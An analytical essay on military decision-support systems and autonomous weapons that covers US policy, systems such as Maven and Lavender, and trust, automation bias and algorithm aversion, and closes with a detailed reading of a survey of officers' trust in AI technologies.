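# When Military Experts Prefer Human Judgement to Automated Weapon Recommendations

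## Weapons that recommend or decide, and what it means to trust them

Armed forces use software that searches sensor data for targets and proposes strikes. Some of their weapons can also find and attack targets on their own once a person activates them. Military officers and other security specialists accept such systems for some missions but prefer human judgement for others, sometimes even when told that the system is highly accurate.

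Suppose targeting software has marked a building as an enemy command post and recommends that a commander strike it. An intelligence analyst who has watched the same drone footage thinks a family lives there. The commander knows that the software makes fewer mistakes than analysts do over many images, but that doesn't settle which of them is right about this building. The commander must also weigh the risk of leaving the enemy a command post against the risk of killing a family and having to answer for it. If the commander sides with the analyst, an observer could not tell from that choice alone whether it showed good sense or a prejudice against machines.

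### From advice to autonomous weapons

The software in this example is a decision-support system, which gives a person information or a recommendation, such as a proposed target, that the person can accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by a person. If people do nothing, an activated autonomous weapon may still fire, but a decision-support system's recommendation leads to no strike.

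Human supervision has several levels between advice and full autonomy. The strictest is a "human in the loop", where a person approves each engagement. With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, no person intervenes after activation, perhaps because the enemy has jammed the radio link. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on military AI, concedes that jamming is the strongest operational argument for autonomy, since a weapon that must wait for approval becomes useless when the link fails.

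US policy classifies weapons slightly differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may track and identify potential targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "every tank of this model" is too broad to count as a selection. The directive classifies a weapon that chooses its own targets as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it, and calls such a weapon "operator-supervised".

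Weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, without a person firing every shot, are decades old. ARI lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles and the Harpy class of loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The older systems, such as Aegis and Patriot, follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident. Newer software learns its rules from examples, and its behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings is much harder to predict.

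The grades describe what a person is entitled to do, not whether they have the time or information to do it. ARI argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under time pressure, and it wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to look at the footage again.

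Decision support can also come close to autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The proposal makes most sense where a staff approves nearly everything the software recommends, because the software has then in effect already made the selection. It also shows how unsettled the vocabulary is. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

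### Systems in use in late 2026

The best-known military AI systems today are decision-support systems. One is the US Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other intelligence data and shows possible targets to staff, who decide what to do about them. It is named after Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to use machine learning to sift drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which twenty people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison covers staffing and speed, but not how often the targets were wrong.

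Most of what is known about Maven's role in the 2026 war against Iran comes from journalists. According to reporting that Kahn and colleagues cite, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used the system extensively, and senior commanders received information in minutes that once took hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time. ARI cites press reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was in use within Maven during these operations. It adds that targeting errors occurred in the same campaign, and that outsiders cannot yet tell whether the analysts were really able to assess the recommendations they received.

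Israel's use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza is the most disputed case. Kahn and colleagues say the two systems generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press accounts said that Lavender produced names and that officers had only seconds to decide on each. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of certainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement (the orders that state when and how force may be used). They base this correction on a single newspaper report, so the question is not settled. If they are right, much of the blame belongs to the people who set that level of certainty rather than to the software.

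Ukraine's Delta has drawn less controversy. It pools data from battlefield sensors, lets units search the data, and uses it to compute recommendations, according to sources that include the Ukrainian defence ministry itself. In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, judges that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise.

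American planners expect AI to take a larger role in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine says that in current practice "a human initiates actions", and envisions future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes AI initiating actions only in future systems.

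### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The official's assurance goes further than the written policy. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". It also does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does.

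The directive does impose tests and reviews. A weapon has to function as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

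Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are operator-supervised systems that shoot at incoming objects to defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones when an attack is too fast or too dense for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. It is unclear how often the review has constrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

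A larger gap affects the commander with the doubtful building. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so on a plain reading it may not cover software that only recommends targets, even though it covers the missile fired at them. CSIS's proposal would close this gap.

The directive may already have changed. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version had become public by late 2026, but the Pentagon did not publish its targeting doctrine and may have withheld an updated directive too. In a letter to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, warned that revisions that shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders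 and operators to exercise human judgement could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians.

### Trust, confidence, approval and reliance

Rules can give an officer the right to reject a recommendation, but whether the officer uses that right depends on various attitudes and habits. In everyday speech, people call all of these "trust", and studies measure them in different ways.

Trust, in the strict sense, is the willingness to rely on a system when its failure would do harm. Confidence is the belief that a system can do a task well. Approval is the view that the armed forces should have a system or may properly use it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the person thinks of it.

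A hypothetical operations officer shows how confidence, approval, trust and reliance can differ in one person. She says in a survey that she has confidence in the software because it recognises tanks better than her analysts do, and she approves of the army buying it. But she does not trust it to pick targets near a town and says she would never let it do so. Six months later, at three in the morning, she accepts all forty of its waiting recommendations, including two at the edge of a town. The survey would have accurately recorded her distrust, and the computer's log would accurately show complete reliance. Real surveys have found a milder version of this split, in officers who approve of systems they do not trust.

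A force can also go abruptly from relying on a system it does not understand to hardly relying on it at all. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recalls that Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People were in the loop both times, but automation had contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing. After the second loss, the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Scharre considers that loss of trust even more catastrophic than the two incidents, though this is debatable.

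Calibrated trust, which matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand, would avoid both extremes. Most of the difficulty is that performance can change with the situation. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. An officer can allow for such a drop only if somebody measures it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, of officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, some of them for identifying targets. Six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after its deployment. The sample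 is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but users of a system that nobody monitors have little basis for calibrating their trust.

Psychologists distinguish two errors in how people trust automated advice. Automation bias means relying on it more than its quality warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide this into errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is as good as or better than the human alternative. Their example of aversion is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

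Both definitions depend on the quality of the advice as well as the decision. The commander who sides with the analyst shows algorithm aversion only if the software's advice on this kind of building, in this place, is at least as good as the analyst's. Without that information, we can't tell whether a stated preference for human judgement is a bias. Hindsight doesn't help much either, because good advice sometimes turns out wrong and poor advice right.

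### Whose judgement the studies measure

The "experts" in this research come from several groups. War-college officers are experienced officers whom the services have sent to study strategy. Many have commanded units, and some will go on to set the rules under which others use these systems. Strike controllers direct aircraft to attack enemies close to friendly troops, so they know one dangerous task in great detail. Serving soldiers may have to fight beside the machines or depend on their output, often without a say in whether a strike goes ahead. Security professionals include officials and analysts who shape defence policy and may never have handled a weapon. None of these jobs makes a person an expert on machine learning, and Kahn and colleagues note that the average officer may lack the training to understand AI risk at a technical level.

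Officers are busy and hard to recruit, so researchers often study cadets or the public instead. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave an identification task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet made a judgement, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. This let the researchers observe reliance on the advice directly instead of asking about it. They compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education.

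The case for using cadets is reasonable. West Point supplies a large share of the army's future leaders, gives all its cadets military training and teaches them about AI. The cadets came from a compulsory course, so the sample did not consist only of technology enthusiasts, although fewer than half of the 529 the course director invited took part. Their trust was also better calibrated than the public's, which is a reason to be wary of inferring officers' behaviour from public surveys.

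But cadets have not yet been commissioned, approved a strike, or lived with the consequences of a bad one. This experience might make officers more suspicious of a machine's advice or more willing to accept it when tired, and comparing cadets with civilians cannot show which.

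## Why a lower error rate does not settle whom to trust

The software's lower error rate is an average over many images, most of which may have been easy. The commander with the doubtful building needs to know how often the software and the analyst each misjudge buildings like this one, and how much harm those mistakes cause.

A simple rule combines the two quantities. In context *c*, for instance a residential street that a drone films from above, prefer the machine if:

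*(machine's error probability in c) × (harm of its errors in c) < (human's error probability in c) × (harm of the human's errors in c)*

Each side of the rule is an expected harm, the average damage per decision. The rule has separate harm terms for the machine and the human because they may make different kinds of mistakes. An analyst who tends to let fighters escape can have the same error rate as a program that tends to mark farmers as fighters, with very different results. The rule includes only the damage, not who is responsible for it.

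### A worked example

In an invented case, a force has to judge 100 possible targets, 90 in open terrain and 10 in crowded streets. An error in the open does one unit of harm, while an error in a crowded street does 20 because more bystanders are near.

| | Cases | Machine's errors | Human's errors | Harm per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open terrain | 90 | 1.8 (2%) | 6.75 (7.5%) | 1 |
| Crowded streets | 10 | 2.2 (22%) | 1.25 (12.5%) | 20 |
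| All cases | 100 | 4 (4%) | 8 (8%) | |
| Expected harm | | 1.8 + 44 = 45.8 | 6.75 + 25 = 31.75 | |

The machine makes half as many mistakes as the human but does 44% more harm, because more than half of its mistakes happen in crowded streets. A force that had to use only one of them everywhere should choose the human. Using the machine in open terrain (1.8 units of harm) and the human in the streets (25 units) would reduce the total harm further, to 26.8 units.

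Nobody can say exactly how much worse a street error is, but the result doesn't depend on the figure of 20. The human is the better single choice whenever a street error does more than about 5.2 times the harm of an error in the open. The figure doesn't affect the divided arrangement, because a street error does the same harm whether the machine or the human makes it, so the better choice in the streets is whichever has the lower error rate there.

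An average error rate can mislead a commander when the software and the analyst disagree. If their errors are independent, and each errs as often on real targets as on false ones, the software would be right in about 68% of disagreements at the overall error rates of 4% for the software and 8% for the analyst, but in only about 34% at the crowded-street rates.

Error rates for street cases are harder to measure than overall error rates, because a trial with the same mix of cases contains only ten of them. A machine that errs in 22% of such cases would still get all ten right about one time in twelve. To expose the weakness, testers would have to stage far more street cases than occur in ordinary use.

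A similar comparison underlies one legal defence of autonomous weapons. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that a state may use such a weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon complies with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks machines may pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but allows that they may take decades to pass it in close fighting in dense cities, or may never do so. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

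Bo, one of Heller's critics, objects that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no human error rate to compare with the machine's. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Bo's objection seems stronger for the commander's problem, because data on marksmanship don't show how often an analyst mistakes a home for a headquarters.

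### When real targets are rare

A system that correctly classifies almost everyone it scans can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In another invented example, a system scans 1,000 people, of whom 10 are valid targets. It flags 95% of the valid targets (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of everyone else (its specificity).

On average, the system flags 9.5 of the 10 targets and 5% of the other 990 people, or 49.5. About 16% of those 59 flags are valid. A force that attacked everyone it flagged would hit about five people it should have left alone for each valid target.

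A vendor could truthfully call this system 95% accurate, because it classifies 950 of the 1,000 people correctly. A system that never flagged anybody would score 99%, because only 10 of them are valid targets. If half of the 1,000 were valid targets, 95% of this system's flags would be correct, with no change to the system itself. With only 10 targets, its specificity would have to reach about 99.9% for 90% of its flags to be correct. Officers who hesitate over a high stated precision may therefore be sensibly asking how common real targets were where it was measured.

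A human lookout with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce an equally bad list. But a second check can help a great deal. If an analyst who is just as accurate as the system reviews the 59 flags, about 11.5 remain, and about 78% of those are valid. This works only if the analyst's errors are independent of the system's. An analyst who studies the same blurred image, or who has already seen the system's result, will tend to repeat its mistakes.

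### Why test results may not carry over

In both examples, the error rates are known and fixed. In practice they come from tests, and each test covers only particular places, users and opponents. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, gives the example of a rifle that may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, but jam more often in a swamp and more often still in a sandy desert. In that desert, a trained marine who keeps clearing the sand out will get better results than a novice. So a single reliability score is of little use unless the task, the surroundings and the user are also known.

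The article also discusses anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source within their search area. They generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. On a test range with only military radars, such a missile could have a perfect record. Over a city, the same rule might lead it to destroy a civilian transmitter. The article blames the person who fired it there, which seems right, but the example also shows that an entirely predictable weapon can do great harm in the wrong place.

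Whether a system deserves trust can also depend on the mission. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a highly lethal drone that a regular army finds trustworthy because it kills enemies dependably. Peacekeepers might find the same drone useless or worse. Wood adds that a system may be better even though it completes fewer strikes, if it withholds them because civilians are near. A test that scored only completed strikes would count the withheld ones as failures.

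Local knowledge is hard to put into a test. In an invented case from the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, an autonomous weapon fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a house with no sniper inside and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who had fought in the area would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor sniper's nest at the hours when patrols passed. But a unit that had arrived the day before would have lacked that knowledge and might have fired too.

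Enemies also work to make test results obsolete. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks notes that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's vision system mistake it for a speed limit sign, without anyone breaking into the car's computer. Danks expects enemies to try very hard to build such tricks, and a weapon that worked despite one enemy's tricks may fail against new ones.

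Engineers, he also says, are good at building systems that work reliably in a particular context, but the systems are much worse at identifying which context they are in or detecting that it has changed. If so, this complicates the division of labour between open terrain and crowded streets, because a machine that is excellent in the open can't be relied on to detect when it has reached the edge of town, and somebody else has to watch for that.

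Cools and Maathuis (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023. They argue that testing can never fully guarantee that a weapon will be reliable in the field, because its subsystems interact in unforeseen ways and it meets unexpected situations during operations. Newer models may cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

### One flaw in many copies

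Independent mistakes and shared ones can produce the same error rate. If 100 human lookouts are each wrong on 5% of days, independently of one another, about five are wrong on a typical day and almost never more than a dozen. Their colleagues can contradict them. If 100 copies of one program share a flaw that appears on 5% of days, the average is still five errors a day, but all 100 copies are wrong on the same days, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

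An enemy who discovers a flaw in an automated system can choose when to exploit it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe such a flaw in deep neural networks, the technique behind most modern image recognition. Specially crafted data can make a network misidentify an image with high confidence. They wrote that the networks then in wide use shared this weakness, and they knew of no full solution.

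People differ from shared software only in degree, since soldiers share training and habits, and one false intelligence report can mislead a whole headquarters. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw can repair every copy. But an enemy may find the flaw first, and a low error rate in past tests gives no assurance that this hasn't already happened.

### Roff and Danks on trust in adaptive weapons

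Better testing may not be enough for weapons that adapt to their surroundings. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that a truly autonomous weapon will be too unpredictable in war for soldiers to trust it the way they trust equipment.

The slides for the talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* distinguish two kinds of trust. "Thin" trust rests on knowing *what* the trusted person or thing will do, and it works only in familiar contexts. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck. "Thick" trust rests on knowing *why* someone acts, so it can extend to situations that nobody has rehearsed. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation.

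An adaptive weapon fits neither pattern. It may do something new even in a familiar setting, so soldiers can't rely on knowing what it will do. It also has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, so they can't easily know why it will act as it does. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

Roff and Danks's argument is limited to machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal. It does not cover a Phalanx gun or a program that only labels vehicles in drone footage. Roff and Danks also blame current methods of buying weapons and training soldiers, which can change. They suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs; training the weapon with its unit; and reforming development and procurement so that everyone involved understands the weapon.

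Britain has since adopted rules in line with this argument. A training card for defence project teams, Principles into Practice's *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, connects the argument to JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 guidance on AI. The guidance calls for qualified staff, explainable design and monitoring throughout a system's life. These measures may not give a soldier anything like the understanding that Roff and Danks want, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help someone under fire.

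### Are human soldiers any more predictable?

The obvious reply is that soldiers are unpredictable too. Heller (2023) says in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Heller believes decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists.

Heller later extends this to testing. No army can train its soldiers for every situation they may meet, and no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death. Autonomous weapons can be tested in far more situations because the tests don't have to stop for meals, sleep or time at home. If the weapons' unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' errors do, Heller sees no moral reason to prefer the soldiers.

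This defeats the claim that unpredictability alone rules out a weapon, but it does not fully answer Roff and Danks, who argue that people have another basis for trusting one another when prediction fails. A lieutenant may not know what a sergeant will do when a crowd blocks the road, but she knows that he wants to keep the platoon alive and doesn't want to shoot children.

Heller's evidence weakens this second basis. He cites research showing that people are very bad at reading one another's mental states, and fear or exhaustion can overwhelm good intentions. The lieutenant may only think she understands the sergeant, so thick trust between soldiers could feel well founded and still be poorly calibrated.

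The dispute also has a legal version. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), reply to Heller that the laws of war were written for human capacities and limitations, so one can doubt machines without having faith in human goodness. Heller counters that most of these laws depend on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, which a machine could learn to recognise. He concedes that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. If such cases are common in a town and rare at sea, his concession fits the decision rule well.

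Wood takes a middle position. He argues that opacity alone can't rule out trust in a machine, because people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds, and that long familiarity can create trust. He compares such machines to military dogs, whose handlers learn when an animal is likely to misbehave and remain responsible for letting it off the leash.

Wood's own example raises a difficulty, because pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Wood admits that familiarity does not lead directly to good predictions and that some technical knowledge is also needed. Familiarity with software is also fragile, since an update can change its behaviour overnight. Roff and Danks are right that a test score is not enough to judge a system in unrehearsed situations, but a handler's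 feeling for the system needs checking against its record as much as the test score does.

### How people abandon a better algorithm

People also distrust machines for bad reasons. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes one of their experimental tasks, in which participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted each student's percentile rank among their classmates from details such as test scores, work experience, and interview and essay quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

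Dietvorst and his colleagues varied what participants learned about how well a model and a human forecaster had performed, then had them choose which of the two to bet on. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed the human. The researchers' explanation was that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

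Under the decision rule, that choice was an error. The stakes were the same whichever forecaster participants chose, the students came from the same kind of pool throughout, and nobody was trying to fool the model, so participants should have chosen the forecaster with the better record. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but it can't show that an officer who loses faith in a targeting program after one bad strike has the same bias.

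Later experiments have found similar drops in reliance. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites 2017 work by Prahl and Van Swol in which people relied less on algorithmic advice after seeing it err. It suggests that people may expect near-perfection from an algorithm at the start, or may doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. Expecting near-perfection is unreasonable, but the doubt may be correct. A program that nobody updates will repeat its mistake when it is given the same image again, while an analyst may remember the earlier error.

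*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, a 2021 experiment on investment advice, found no initial aversion to the algorithm. The adoption rate was 56% for a human adviser and 57.7% for an algorithm that gave no explanations. By the seventh day the algorithm was about 16 percentage points ahead. After the advice failed, adoption fell back to 56% for the human and 54% for the algorithm. The algorithm lost its whole lead after one failure, which resembles the earlier finding, but people did not then abandon it for the human. The participants came from an online work platform and may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

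People seem more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found this effect in a 2018 follow-up that let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a preregistered conceptual replication with 280 participants, found it again. Similarly, officers may accept decision-support software more readily than an autonomous weapon partly because they can overrule the software, regardless of which does less harm.

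Experts are not immune to the bias against algorithms and may be more prone to it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports from earlier research that whether people favour or avoid algorithms depends on the context, and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field. This is a warning to commanders and analysts, who are experts in their own field. But experts sometimes have knowledge that the algorithm lacks, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether they rejected a recommendation because of that knowledge or because of bias.

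### Telling caution from aversion

A useful test is to imagine the same advice coming from a person with the same record in the same kind of case. A commander who would accept it from the person but not from the machine should be able to explain why the machine's errors are more likely or more harmful here than its record suggests. For example, the trials may have included hardly any crowded streets, the enemy may have learned to disguise its vehicles, or every copy of the program may share a flaw discovered last week.

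The reason must also be testable. If new trials include plenty of streets and the machine still does less expected harm there than the analysts, the commander should change their mind. Continuing to refuse without a new reason shows algorithm aversion. Refusing before those trials was still justified if the evidence at the time supported the worry, even if the machine later proves to have been right.

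A record of decisions is therefore not enough to diagnose algorithm aversion. In their experiment with cadets, Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to follow correct algorithmic advice as algorithm aversion. They acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. To distinguish aversion from confidence, researchers would need to compare how the same person treats equally good human and algorithmic advice, and learn something about that person's reasons.

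The test has to include harm as well as accuracy. Suppose the software is right in 68% of its disagreements with the analyst over buildings like the one in the footage. The commander could accept this figure and still call off the strike. With a 32% chance that a family is inside, holding fire does less expected harm if killing the family would be more than about twice as bad as sparing the command post.

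## How officers' trust varies with purpose, accuracy and supervision

A commander who calls off the strike for that reason weighs the software's accuracy against the harm of a mistake. Surveys give some idea of whether officers generally think this way. Most of the evidence about American officers comes from Paul Lushenko, an army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023 he ran two experiments with officers there and at the Naval War College.

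### An experiment with nine features

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes the more detailed of the two, a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described system to measure how much each one changes the answer. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable responses, according to Lushenko's earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. Lushenko surveyed the officers he could reach rather than a random sample of the armed forces, but the services draw their future generals and admirals from these colleges.

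He asked the officers to imagine that the US Army had begun using a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an enemy of comparable strength. He described the technology by nine features: where it operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), its purpose, how precise it was, how much control people kept, how many civilians it harmed, how many friendly soldiers it saved, how much it contributed to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it.

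Each officer rated nine technologies with randomly combined features from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), which produced over 800 ratings. An officer might read about an airborne system that collects intelligence with moderate precision and no human supervision, harms at most two civilians, saves about twenty soldiers, contributes little to the mission, operates under US regulation and is also used by France. Some combinations were odd, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. Lushenko also showed the officers one scenario twice, before and after the other nine, and the two answers matched 87% of the time, so the officers probably did not answer carelessly.

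Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition combines confidence in a system with willingness to use it. The officers gave a single rating for both, and they did not have to use any system.

### What moved the officers' ratings

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so the neutral answer of 3 becomes .5. His main statistic is the marginal mean, the average rating of all the technologies that share one level of one feature. The marginal mean for maximum precision, for example, is the average of all ratings of maximally precise technologies, roughly a third of the total, regardless of their other eight features. Those eight features vary at random, so each group of ratings contains a similar mixture of them. A difference between the averages for maximum and moderate precision therefore reflects precision,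 apart from sampling error.

| Feature | Level | Marginal mean | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | .68 | .64–.72 |
| | Protection | .66 | .62–.69 |
| | Strikes | about .61 | |
| Precision | Maximum | .70 | .67–.73 |
| | Substantial | .62 | .59–.65 |
| | Moderate | .59 | .56–.63 |
| Control | Shared by person and machine | .68 | .65–.71 |
| | Fully autonomous | .59 | .56–.62 |
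| Civilian casualties | Fewest (0–2) | about .78 | |
| | Most | .47 | .43–.50 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | Fewest (0–2) | .58 | .54–.61 |
| Contribution to mission | High | .67 | .64–.70 |
| | Medium | about .62 | |
| Regulation | International | .67 | .64–.70 |
| | United States | .66 | .63–.69 |
| | None | about .58 | |

The entries marked "about" come from subtraction. Intelligence collection, for example, raised trust by .07 compared with strikes, which puts strikes at about .61.

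The effect of purpose is fairly small, as .07 is a little over a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. The advantage of protection over strikes (.05) is also less certain, since a difference that large could arise by chance more than one time in twenty even if officers trusted both uses equally. Lushenko treats it as statistically significant because he accepts a threshold of one in ten.

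Precision mattered more. Trust rose by .11 between moderate and maximum precision, but the step from moderate to substantial added only .03, and the confidence intervals for those two levels overlap heavily. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems that leave no human to hold accountable, which is a sensible demand where real targets are rare.

The effect of precision may also understate how much officers care about accuracy. In real life they would expect a less precise weapon to kill more civilians, but here each description stated civilian casualties separately, so they did not have to guess them from the precision.

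Officers trusted technologies most when a person and the machine shared control, less when a person operated them manually, and least when the machine was fully autonomous. They minded full autonomy more when the technology carried out strikes, a combination that lowered trust by .12. Shared control raised trust by about as much when the technology protected troops or relayed communications.

Civilian casualties had the largest effect. Trust was .31 lower at the highest casualty level than at the lowest, a difference nearly three times the gain from maximum precision. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Lushenko chose how far apart to set the levels of each feature, and a wider range of casualties would have a larger effect. Even so, trust fell once civilian deaths exceeded 20 to 22, however much the technology contributed to the mission. One officer would accept civilian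 casualties if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers", but distrusted a system that might harm a thousand or more civilians to save at most two soldiers.

Officers' trust seems to have depended on whether anyone regulated the technology at all. Lushenko stresses their preference for international regulation, but the table shows that US regulation did almost as well, and the difference is not statistically significant. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, but Lushenko did not assign that opinion at random, so it may not have caused their trust.

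Lushenko expected officers to put more trust in ground-based technologies and in ones that adversaries also use, but he found neither effect. The first result does not contradict earlier research in which strike controllers preferred piloted aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, because Lushenko varied where a technology operated, not whether it had a pilot on board.

### Lower trust and outright distrust

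Officers' average trust in autonomous weapons fell below the midpoint of the scale only at the highest level of civilian casualties, and then only slightly, so the averages do not show that officers distrust these weapons. Full autonomy scored .59, or about 3.4 on the original scale, which is between neutral and trusting. The averages for strikes and moderate precision were also above the midpoint.

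However, each marginal mean averages across attractive and unattractive technologies. The .59 for full autonomy includes machines that only gather intelligence or relay messages. A fully autonomous strike weapon of moderate precision combines three unpopular features. If their effects add up, its score would be about .52, which is almost neutral, and the officers' extra dislike of autonomous strikes might push it lower. This estimate is rough, but it is closer than any single figure in the table to how these officers would judge such a weapon.

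An average can also hide a divided group. A score of .59 could mean that nearly everyone was mildly positive, or that 59% of ratings were at the top of the scale and 41% at the bottom. A force could introduce the technology without much trouble in the first case, but in the second many officers might refuse to use it.

Lushenko sometimes describes his effects as changes in the probability of trust, which can be misread. A rise of .11 means that the average rating went up by a little under half a point on the five-point scale, not that another 11% of officers came to trust the technology.

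### From battlefield technology to strategic advice

Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about AI in decisions at the strategic level of war, where leaders debate whether to use force abroad. But the officers had read about a technology that Army forces use in a war already under way and that sometimes carries out strikes. His Modern War Institute article describes the same research as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield, which better fits the question the officers were asked.

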